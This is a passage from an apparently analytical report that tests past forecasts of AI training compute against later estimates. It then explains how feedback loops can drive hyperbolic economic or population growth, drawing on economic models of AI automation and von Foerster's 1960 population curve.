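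The fitted growth rate is slower for the full period than for either half because the second half's trend line starts below the end of the first. The first line ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, because a handful of very large runs from 2015 to 2017, including the AlphaGo programs, pull up the end of the first line.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat the largest models as a separate trend that began in late 2015, when a few companies started spending far more than anyone else. On this view, OpenAI had mixed two trends and counted the jump between them as growth. Sevilla's team was not confident in the distinction. They had picked out the large-scale models by eye and then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, but other reasonable thresholds also gave doubling times of 10 to 12 months for the largest models since 2016.

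Estimates of the trend still depend on whether they include the AlphaGo programs. In a larger study in 2024, Epoch AI looked at models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. Their training compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but 3.3-fold with them. Epoch left the two out because they spent most of their compute on simulated games to generate training data. That is a reasonable basis for exclusion, but Epoch said its account of the slowdown remained sensitive to such choices.

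### Epoch's projection of 2022

In 2022 Epoch AI used the data of Sevilla and colleagues to project the size of the largest training run decades ahead. It assumed that compute would double every six months until a reversion date, then return to the older doubling time of about 20 months. To choose that date, Epoch repeated Carey's calculation of when such growth becomes unaffordable, replacing his faster growth rate with the six-month doubling time.

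| Scenario | Years for computing costs to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised hardware | Years until reversion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 | Few or none | 8 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 | 6 | 18 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is 9.3 years, so fast growth would end around 2031. Epoch simulated 10,000 paths, each with its own growth rates and reversion date. The median for 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶.

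xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch later estimated its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is six times the median and well above the range. If the estimate is right, Grok 3 had already passed the range a few months earlier. Sevilla and Edelman believe that xAI made Grok 4 by adding reinforcement learning to Grok 3, and that this addition took less compute than Grok 3 itself. They also described 10²⁹ operations as a thousand times the scale of current runs, which would put a typical leading run near 10²⁶, inside the range. But Epoch had projected the largest run, so Grok 4 is the fairer comparison.

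The miss had three causes of similar size. First, the starting level was too low by a factor of two. Epoch's formula lets growth fade gradually, to an average of about 3.75-fold a year by 2025. Working backward from the 2025 median at that rate gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the start of 2022, close to the largest run known at the time. A line from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which rises 4.3-fold a year, passes through 3 × 10²⁴ at that date. Second, the formula's slower growth added a factor of about 1.6 by July 2025. Third, the remaining factor of two comes from a difference in dates. If the projected figure refers to the start of 2025, xAI had another half-year of growth before it released Grok 4.

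Epoch's growth rate was nearly right, and its starting level contributed slightly more to the error. The range did not account for uncertainty in that level, because Epoch varied the growth rates and the reversion date but started every path from the same point. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their compute estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of two. A range that allowed for this, and for the possibility that the largest known run was below the trend, would have come much closer to including Grok 4.

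Epoch called its figures "projections, not predictions". They showed what past trends implied, not Epoch's best guess of the future, so the miss does not count against Epoch's judgment the way Brockman's counts against his. One of Epoch's main reasons for doubting the projection was that Moore's law might break down, which would have made the figures too high, but by 2025 they were too low. The reversion dates fall between 2030 and 2040, so nobody can score them yet.

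### Forecasts of a slowdown

Some forecasters still used OpenAI's rate in 2022 to show that it could not last. Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the 3.4-month doubling in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They calculated that by the end of 2025 one model would need every graphics chip in every data centre for three years, so developers would have had to start training it at the end of 2022.

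Lohn and Musser were right that this was impossible, and they asked whether the trend had already ended. One of their own figures suggests it had. They put the compute of one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times that of a landmark model from 2012, which means compute doubled every five months over those eight years, rather than every 3.4 months.

Lohn and Musser's advice has held up less well. According to CSET's summary, they thought further progress would require shifting partly from increasing compute to more efficient methods and narrower applications. Developers did improve their methods, but they also kept enlarging their training runs. Training Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Lohn and Musser had shown that one growth rate was unsustainable, but not which lower rates could be sustained.

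In 2024 Epoch AI put that lower rate at four- to fivefold a year and recommended it as a baseline for the near future. To check it, Epoch started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations and calculated how large the record training run should have been when later models came out. Fourfold growth gives 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra of December 2023. Fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimates of the actual figures, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall between the fourfold and fivefold projections.

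This was an easy test, because Epoch had used the same models to choose the rate. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have estimated a yearly growth factor of 3.2 for all notable models or 6.9 for the largest ones. A forecaster in 2020 would then have expected GPT-4's training to take between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That range is wide, but it contains the actual figure, and both ends are within a factor of four of it.

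Grok 4 is a harder test because it came out more than a year after Epoch published the rate. If training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra's level, it would have reached 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 falls within that range.

### A smaller GPT-5

A month after Grok 4 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than the one before it. OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. Each earlier GPT generation had been about 100 times larger than the last. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations for its initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the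 really big AI models gone?*

In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments rather than final training runs, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A company can therefore increase its spending on chips while its largest run stays the same size or shrinks, so GPT-5 is not evidence that compute in general had stopped growing. Forecasts of investment and forecasts of the largest model's compute need separate baselines.

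Sevilla and Edelman thought in 2025 that growth in the largest runs had probably already fallen below fivefold a year. If compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4, a run released in September 2026 would have taken 2.5 to 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations. If growth fell to between 2.5- and 3-fold, as they expect once training runs stop getting longer, the figure would be 1.4 to 1.8 × 10²⁷. The two cases differ by a factor of less than two, which is about the error in a single estimate, so it will take two or three more years of records to tell them apart unless developers publish exact figures.

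### Fast progress or expensive progress

OpenAI presented its trend as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel replied that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, he argued, they had overestimated both how much progress each increase produced and how long the growth could last.

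A simplified example shows the first part of the argument. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every year and compute is its only cause. An observer who thinks compute doubles every 18 months will credit each doubling of compute with 1.5 doublings of capability. If compute actually doubles every 3.4 months, each doubling of compute produces only 0.28 doublings of capability. The observer should then expect much smaller gains from a given increase in compute, and should expect capability growth to slow sharply when compute growth returns to normal.

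Garfinkel thought this should be the default reading because people in other fields treat rapidly rising research costs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research without finding drugs any faster. He acknowledged one good objection, that if a system needs some fixed amount of compute to match human abilities, faster growth reaches that amount sooner, however little each doubling adds along the way. But he doubted that anyone could convincingly identify that amount.

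Carey used estimates collected by AI Impacts of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain to calculate how many operations 18 years of simulation would take. The median was about 6 × 10²⁶. He expected the largest training run to reach that figure by early 2022 if the trend continued, and Grok 4 came close to it in 2025. But the estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred billion, so Carey was right to doubt that the median was a useful guide to what a model of that size could do.

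Garfinkel's main prediction did worse. He expected progress to slow fairly soon, barring major changes, and thought people would be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then. Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs did slow, from about 3.5 doublings a year to two. No single measure of capability covers the whole period, but Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, when training compute was growing no faster than before. Reasoning models may be the sort of major change he allowed for.

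The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of language models' improvement in the decade ending in 2024 to larger scale, so compute was the main driver, as both OpenAI and Garfinkel assumed. Progress also required large increases in compute, since Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute makes a model's time horizon only 2.8 times as long. That requirement slows progress when developers can no longer increase their inputs, but chipmakers managed to increase theirs for decades. The remaining disagreement is about how long investment can keep growing, and Garfinkel was too pessimistic about this.

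### Why the fastest growth stopped so early

Carey had calculated that the 2018 trend would become too expensive for private companies after about four years. The trend broke almost immediately, while training was still cheap. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Even the highest of these is less than a five-hundredth of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could spend.

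Epoch AI suggests that the fast growth came from researchers catching up with the hardware already available. In 2012 they trained models on very little of it, and once they saw that larger models worked better, they could increase training compute quickly by using more. OpenAI's historical data fit this account. Most of the systems it studied used one to eight graphics chips between 2012 and 2014, and the large ones used 10 to 100 in the next two years. Beyond about 10²² operations, developers needed dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build.

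Epoch is not confident in this explanation. Sevilla and colleagues list others, including engineering problems, limited budgets and large models that companies kept secret. They also mention the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, but that came too late to start a slowdown that Epoch dates to around 2018. If the catching-up explanation is right, a forecaster in 2018 could have predicted the slowdown by asking how many chips a typical laboratory already had, instead of how much money a government could raise.

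A forecaster who started from GPT-3 and extended the growth rate of Lyzhov's three slow years, which Lyzhov himself did not do, would have expected the largest training run in mid-2025 to use at most 10²⁴ operations. That is 500 times too low, an error almost as large as Brockman's in the other direction. Fourfold annual growth, the average that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2010 to 2022, gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations from the same starting point, about 30 percent below the estimate for Grok 4.

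## Judging whether a feedback loop will produce hyperbolic growth

Forecasts of AI training compute went wrong mainly over how long fast growth would last. A forecaster can make the opposite mistake when a quantity helps to produce its own growth, because the growth rate may then rise. To judge whether it will, he can use this equation:

**dx/dt = a × x^(1+b)**

In the equation dx/dt = a × x^(1 + b), *x* is the quantity, dx/dt is the amount it gains per year, and *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the growth rate, a × x^b. If *b* is 0, the growth rate is always *a*, so growth is exponential. If *b* is above 0, the growth rate rises with *x*, and growth is hyperbolic. For example, each doubling of *x* doubles the growth rate if *b* is 1 and raises it by 41 percent if *b* is 0.5. If *b* is negative, the growth rate falls as *x* gets larger.

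### Why the curve becomes infinite

The equation is easiest to solve by following x^(−b) instead of *x*. Its yearly change is −b × x^(−b−1) × dx/dt, and substituting the equation for dx/dt leaves −a × b, which is constant. So x^(−b) falls in a straight line and must reach zero on a definite date, which can happen only if *x* becomes infinite. If *x* starts at x₀ and grows at first at a rate *g*, then after *t* years

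**x = x₀ / (1 − b × g × t)^(1/b),**

and the curve becomes infinite at **t = 1/(b × g)**.

The same formula gives the time left at any later point if *g* is the growth rate at that point. Doubling *x* multiplies the growth rate by 2^b, which multiplies the time left by 2^(−b). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for a quantity that initially grows at 2 percent a year, compounded continuously.

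| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling (years) | 34.7 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| Second doubling | 34.7 | 20.7 | 12.5 |
| Third doubling | 34.7 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| Fourth doubling | 34.7 | 10.4 | 3.1 |
| Year when growth reaches 30 percent | never | 93 | 47 |
| Size in that year, compared with the start | – | 225-fold | 15-fold |
| Year when the curve becomes infinite | never | 100 | 50 |

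Some people reject such models altogether because the equation must fail before that date. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, replies that every model applies only within a limited range and may still be informative before it fails. In the last column of the table, growth reaches 30 percent when the quantity is only 15 times its original size, so the equation could fail soon afterward and still have correctly predicted a huge acceleration.

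The quantity's room to grow therefore matters more than the date when the equation reaches infinity. When *x* has grown *M*-fold, its growth rate has risen M^b-fold. If *b* were only 0.1, the quantity would have to grow nearly 600 billion-fold for its growth rate to rise from 2 to 30 percent. Such growth is mathematically hyperbolic, but the quantity would reach some limit long before anyone noticed much acceleration.

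Growth can also keep accelerating without output ever becoming infinite. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) distinguishes a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite on a particular date. A Type I explosion occurs in the paper's model when machines do all the work of producing goods and technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Each machine then produces ever more new machines per year, so the growth rate grows exponentially.

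### Where b comes from

For technology, *b* depends on the research equation used earlier for Moore's law, in which the growth rate of the level of technology, *A*, is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β). *R* is research input, and β reflects how quickly progress becomes harder.

If the loop is fully closed, doubling *A* also doubles *R*. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so *b* equals λ − β. This is positive only if **r = λ/β** is above 1, where *r* is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of technology increases research enough that the next doubling takes less time.

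The runs below start at 10 percent a year and set λ to 1, so that *b* is 1 − 1/r.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling (years) | 8.1 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Second doubling | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Third doubling | 14.6 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Fourth doubling | 19.7 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Fifth doubling | 26.5 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Growth rate after five doublings | 2.3% | 10% | 22% |
| Size after 20 years | 4.2-fold | 7.4-fold | 14.6-fold |

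All three runs contain the same feedback loop, but only the last one accelerates. At an *r* of 0.7, research input keeps rising, but the difficulty of the problems rises faster.

A feedback loop produces steady growth on its own only if *r* is exactly 1, which would be a strange coincidence. Davidson calls this a knife-edge condition and finds that many economic models of steady growth depend on one. He thinks it about 75 percent likely that the past century's steady growth came from a growing population, which supplied more researchers as ideas became harder to find. In that case, the loop would have slowed down without this outside input, so a long exponential trend is not evidence that *r* is close to 1.

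### When machines grow as well

Bloom and his co-authors estimate that β is about 3 for the American economy, which implies an *r* of about 0.32. This is below the threshold of 1 for hyperbolic growth, but that threshold assumes that technology is the only thing output can increase. Some output is also invested in machines and buildings, which produce more output, so an *r* below 1 doesn't by itself rule out hyperbolic growth.

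Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add this second loop. In their model, output equals technology times capital raised to a power κ (they use a different letter). Suppose output rises by 1 percent and the extra spending on research and investment is in proportion. In the long run technology rises by *r* percent and capital by 1 percent, which together raise output by r + κ percent. Growth accelerates if

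**r + κ > 1.**

With an *r* of 0.32, κ must exceed 0.68 for growth to be hyperbolic. Capital earns roughly 40 percent of American income today, which puts κ near 0.4 and *r* + κ near 0.7. If AI and robots could do all the work people do, capital would include the workforce. Doubling capital would then double output, so κ would be about 1 and *r* + κ about 1.32. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth would become hyperbolic even though ideas get harder to find.

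The acceleration would be gradual, though. Suppose κ and λ are both 1. Doubling both capital and cumulative research then multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. With 2.5 times as much output to invest and only twice as much capital and research to add to, the growth rate of capital and research rises by 25 percent. This makes *b* about 0.24. For growth to rise from 3 to 30 percent through this loop alone, output would have to increase more than 13,000-fold, which would take about 124 years.

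Erdil and Besiroglu's own figures suggest that resources might run short before growth reaches 30 percent. About 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, which leaves room for a 67-fold increase. They estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. If output per unit of land stayed the same, growth would rise from 3 percent to only about 8 percent before the land ran out. If energy were the limit instead, growth would reach about 16 percent. Better technology would loosen both limits, but a forecast of 30 percent growth has to rest on more than increasing returns.

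### Inputs that do not grow with output

A feedback loop can break because output stops producing one of the inputs. Davidson argues that this happened to the loop between population and technology around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. The loop is also incomplete in the model Whitfill and colleagues use to forecast METR's time horizon. In that model, better algorithms do not lead to more compute, so there can be no runaway progress.

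More often, output increases some research inputs but not others. Suppose *r* is 1.3, but a 1 percent rise in the inputs that money can buy raises total research input by only 0.7 percent, because the rest comes from a fixed number of scientists. The effective return is then 1.3 × 0.7, or 0.91, which is below 1, so growth slows down instead of accelerating.

Aghion and his co-authors calculate how much automation would be enough for hyperbolic growth in this intermediate case. They treat each input's exponent as the share of tasks that machines can do. If machines can do all research tasks and *r* is 0.32, they must also do 68 percent of the tasks in producing goods, the same threshold as Erdil and Besiroglu's. If machines can do only half of the research tasks, they must do 84 percent of the goods tasks. So growth could become hyperbolic without full automation.

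This holds only if producers can fairly easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how far producers shift towards an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. The 68 and 84 percent thresholds assume an elasticity of exactly 1. Below 1, producers spend a shrinking share of their money on whatever gets cheaper, and the input that stays scarce increasingly limits output. Aghion and colleagues find that growth in that case does not explode unless machines can do every task.

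The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slow productivity growth take up more of it. Overall growth then depends increasingly on activities that are essential but hard to improve.

### How much difference the last tasks make

Automation can produce a large one-time gain even when bottlenecks remain. Suppose machines can do nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost, and people move to the remaining tenth. If every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise tenfold, because each remaining task gets ten times as many workers. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output can rise 100-fold, because producers can partly replace scarce human work with abundant machine work.

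Erdil and Besiroglu use the second case to argue that growth could be explosive even without full automation. A 100-fold rise in output takes about 18 years at 30 percent a year, so it would count as explosive growth if the automation happened within that time. They cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, though the elasticity between tasks may differ. With a quarter of tasks left and an elasticity of a third, output would rise only eightfold, which takes about eight years at 30 percent. These gains also assume practically unlimited machine work. If AI added nine times as much work as people do now, even full automation would raise output only tenfold.

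The pace of automation matters as much as its extent. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machine work is nearly free, output is proportional to 1/f², where *f* is the share of tasks that still need people. If machines take over 1 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows by 2 percent a year indefinitely. Aghion and colleagues simulated this kind of automation and got steady growth, with capital earning only about a third of income even as the share of automated tasks approached 100 percent.

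But if machines take over 1 percent of the *original* tasks each year, growth also starts at 2 percent and then accelerates. It reaches 23 percent when the remaining share falls from 10 to 9 percent, and 300 percent when it falls from 2 to 1 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect something closer to this pattern, because removing the final bottlenecks has the largest effect. The two patterns would look the same in early growth figures, so much of the disagreement is about whether the last tasks are ordinary tasks that take longer to automate or tasks that machines will never do.

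### The numbers behind explosive growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. He gives it a probability of over 10 percent this century, because he thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and more than a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. In a survey he cites, forecasters' average prediction for growth in output per person up to 2100 was only 2.1 percent a year, although the survey did not ask them to consider advanced AI.

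Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Their argument depends heavily on the cost of adding AI workers. They calculate that even with no technological progress, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs at most $150,000 × s^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output the economy invests. They estimate this cost at $15,000, based on hardware prices in 2023 and a guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, investing 20 percent of output would be enough, and many countries have reached that share.

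This would be fast exponential growth, not hyperbolic growth. Growth would speed up because output could buy workers, but the growth rate would not have to keep rising. The estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, though. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would bring the cost back to $15,000 after about eight years. They leave out robots and do not allow for buyers bidding up the price of chips. They also estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

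### Nordhaus's tests and Jones's weak links

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks whether the data show any sign of such an acceleration. In his model, information technology improves quickly and everything else slowly. Growth accelerates if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1. If it is below 1, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and the productivity of capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years.

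He then lists six signs that should appear beforehand, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital and an ever faster fall in the price of capital goods. American productivity grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, and its growth rate trended slightly downward. Capital goods kept getting cheaper relative to wages, but no faster than before. Capital's share, however, rose by 0.47 percentage points a year after 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when that share reaches 80 percent, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson counts four of the six trends as moving in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

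The tests are good evidence that computers had not started an acceleration by 2014. They are much weaker evidence about later decades, because growth in Nordhaus's simulation looks ordinary for a long time before it accelerates. Davidson accepts the missing signs as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years of 2021, but not later. More fundamentally, the tests measure how well past technology could replace other inputs, whereas the explosive-growth argument concerns AI that would replace them much more easily. The date of 2100 therefore depends on the assumption that the elasticity stays the same.

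Charles Jones takes a position between these views in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, which has been about 2 percent a year for 150 years, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, an increase of between 26 and 27 doublings. At 2 percent a year, income per person goes through fewer than one and a half doublings in 50 years. The progress in this one input did little to speed up growth in the whole economy, because people still had to do the tasks that computers could not.

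That comparison is a strong argument against expecting rapid growth from a technology that does only some tasks well. The argument is weaker for AI that can do nearly all tasks, because few weak links would remain. Those few would still determine how far output could rise and how long the rise would take.

### How fast the circle turns

A feedback loop can have high returns and still accelerate slowly, because output takes time to become new input. In the earlier example with a *b* of 1, the fourth doubling takes 3.1 years. If a chip factory ordered at the start of that doubling took four years to build, the economy would more than double before the factory opened. Companies would have to base their orders on the economy's future size, and if they were unwilling to, investment would grow more slowly than the example assumes. Growth would already be 16 percent when the fourth doubling began,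 so the delay would not prevent a large acceleration, but it could limit how far growth rose.

Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model of AI workers. They also note that China's economy has sustained about 10 percent annual growth and briefly reached 15 percent, half the rate explosive growth requires. But China was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which is faster than inventing it.

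### Looking for acceleration in the data

When *b* is 1, a forecaster can test for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1/x against time, as Nielsen (2017) does in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*. Hyperbolic growth appears as the straight falling line from the derivation, which reaches zero on the date when the fitted curve becomes infinite. Exponential growth appears as a curve that falls ever more slowly. For other values of *b*, the forecaster has to plot x^(−b), so a bend in the plot of 1/x does not by itself rule out hyperbolic growth.

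The plot of 1/*x* can hide a recent slowdown, because large values of *x* all end up close to zero. The hyperbolic series at the start of this report rises from 100 to 2,000 by year 19. If the actual value that year were only 1,000, the point would miss the line by 5 percent of the line's original height. A forecaster could easily overlook that gap, even though the forecast was double the actual value.

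Nielsen also plots the growth rate against the size of the quantity, which gives a flat line for exponential growth and a rising one for hyperbolic growth. This plot shows a slowdown more clearly but is sensitive to noise. With a *b* of 0.24, doubling an economy raises its growth rate from 3 percent to only about 3.5 percent. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, detecting that difference reliably would take about a century of data at each rate. The method works best on series that span many doublings, such as the long history of world population.

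### A checklist for a suspected loop

Growth will not keep accelerating if the loop is open, if an essential input is fixed, or if returns are below the threshold, although it may still jump to a higher rate for a time. If the loop passes all three tests, the length of the cycle affects how soon the acceleration matters. The table applies the questions to the American economy and to a hypothetical one in which machines can do all human work.

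| Question | United States today | Machines can do all work |
|---|---|---|
| Is the circle closed? | Only partly. Output pays for research and machines but no longer leads to more people. | Yes, if output buys AI researchers and workers. |
| Can every essential input grow? | No. The number of workers grows slowly, whatever happens to output. | For a time. Land and energy eventually run short. |
| Are returns above the threshold? | No. The sum r + κ is about 0.7. | Probably. The sum is about 1.3, if research stays as productive as Bloom and his co-authors found. |
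| How long is each cycle? | Two decades or more to raise and train a researcher. | Months to buy chips, and four to five years to build a new chip factory. |
| Does growth rise with size in the data? | No. Productivity growth drifted down from 1949 to 2014. | No such economy exists to measure. |

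## World population and output as a test of hyperbolic forecasts

The best-known hyperbolic forecast came due on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published it in the journal *Science* in 1960. They took estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted the curve

**N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,**

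where *N* is the number of people in year *t*. The bracket counts the years left, and *N* becomes infinite when it reaches zero. In the hyperbolic equation of the last section, this makes *b* about 1.01, so doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate.

The exact day was partly a joke, since the fit left the date uncertain by 5.5 years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. The more serious argument behind the curve was that animals compete for food and space as their numbers grow, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at improving its living conditions.

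The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates from *World Population Prospects 2024*. It also shows an exponential forecast that starts from the 1960 population and extends the 1950s growth rate of 1.8 percent a year. All figures are in billions.

| Year | Hyperbolic curve | Exponential forecast | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.62 | 3.97 | 4.07 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.26 | 6.17 |
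| 2020 | 28.6 | 9.01 | 7.89 |

The hyperbolic curve was 11 percent too low in 1975, 14 percent too high in 2000 and 3.6 times too high in 2020. It crossed the actual population around 1993. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) gives the same date. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. But the exponential forecast was closer on all three dates, and a 1958 United Nations projection of about 6.3 billion people in 2000 was within 2 percent of the actual figure.

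### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that growth rises with population, but they had no economic model to explain it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which assumes a fixed amount of land. If *A* is the level of technology and *p* the population, output is A × p^α, with α below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A × p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.

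Kremer then assumes, following the economist Thomas Malthus, that people have more surviving children when income is above some basic level and fewer when it is below. Better technology therefore raises income only until the population grows enough to bring it back down. In the long run, the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

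To close the loop, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use an invention at once, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas for all to share. Technology then grows at a rate g × p, where *g* is research productivity per person, and

**growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α).**

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) independently supports the Malthusian part. It compares countries in the centuries before 1500 and finds that those with better technology or more productive land had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

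Kremer tested the whole model on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, regressing the population's growth rate on its size at the start of each period. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth 0.52 percentage points faster (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires, and population explained 92 percent of the variation in growth. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the slope would have been zero. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, and the 1960 curve implies 0.53.

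### Regions cut off by rising seas

World population and its growth rate both rose over time, so a third factor that also rose could have produced the correlation. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised sea levels and cut off most contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the regions with more land should have had more advanced technology by 1500, when Europeans had just restored contact.

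| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set *g*) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

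Five regions are a small sample, and the Old World had other advantages, such as more wild animals suited to domestication. The calculation also badly underestimates population density in the Americas, giving less than a sixth of the actual figure. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, Kremer needed a value of g/(1 − α) about six times as high as his regression gave. The comparison is therefore good evidence that larger populations helped technology advance, but not that one constant law governed the process.

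### The link that broke

The loop broke at the link from higher output to more people, because richer families had fewer children. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

In Kremer's fuller model, populations need time to respond to better technology. As technology improves faster, they fall behind and income per person slowly rises. At low incomes, more income means more surviving children, but at higher incomes parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child, so they have fewer children. Accelerating growth therefore eventually raises incomes enough to slow population growth, which undermines the acceleration. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the same reason for the old pattern ending in about 1960.

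Estimates of when population growth peaked differ by a few years. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy puts the peak at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the rate has since halved. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News cites, places the peak in the early 1960s. Growth dipped during China's famine of 1959 to 1961 and then rebounded, so the peak year probably depends on how much an estimate smooths the data. In Kremer's figures, growth averaged 1.82 percent a year in the 1950s, 2.02 in the 1960s, 1.86 in the 1970s and 1.81 in the 1980s.

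Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. Some governments did restrict births, above all China's, but in most countries parents chose to have fewer children.

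### What forecasters could have seen in 1960 and 1970

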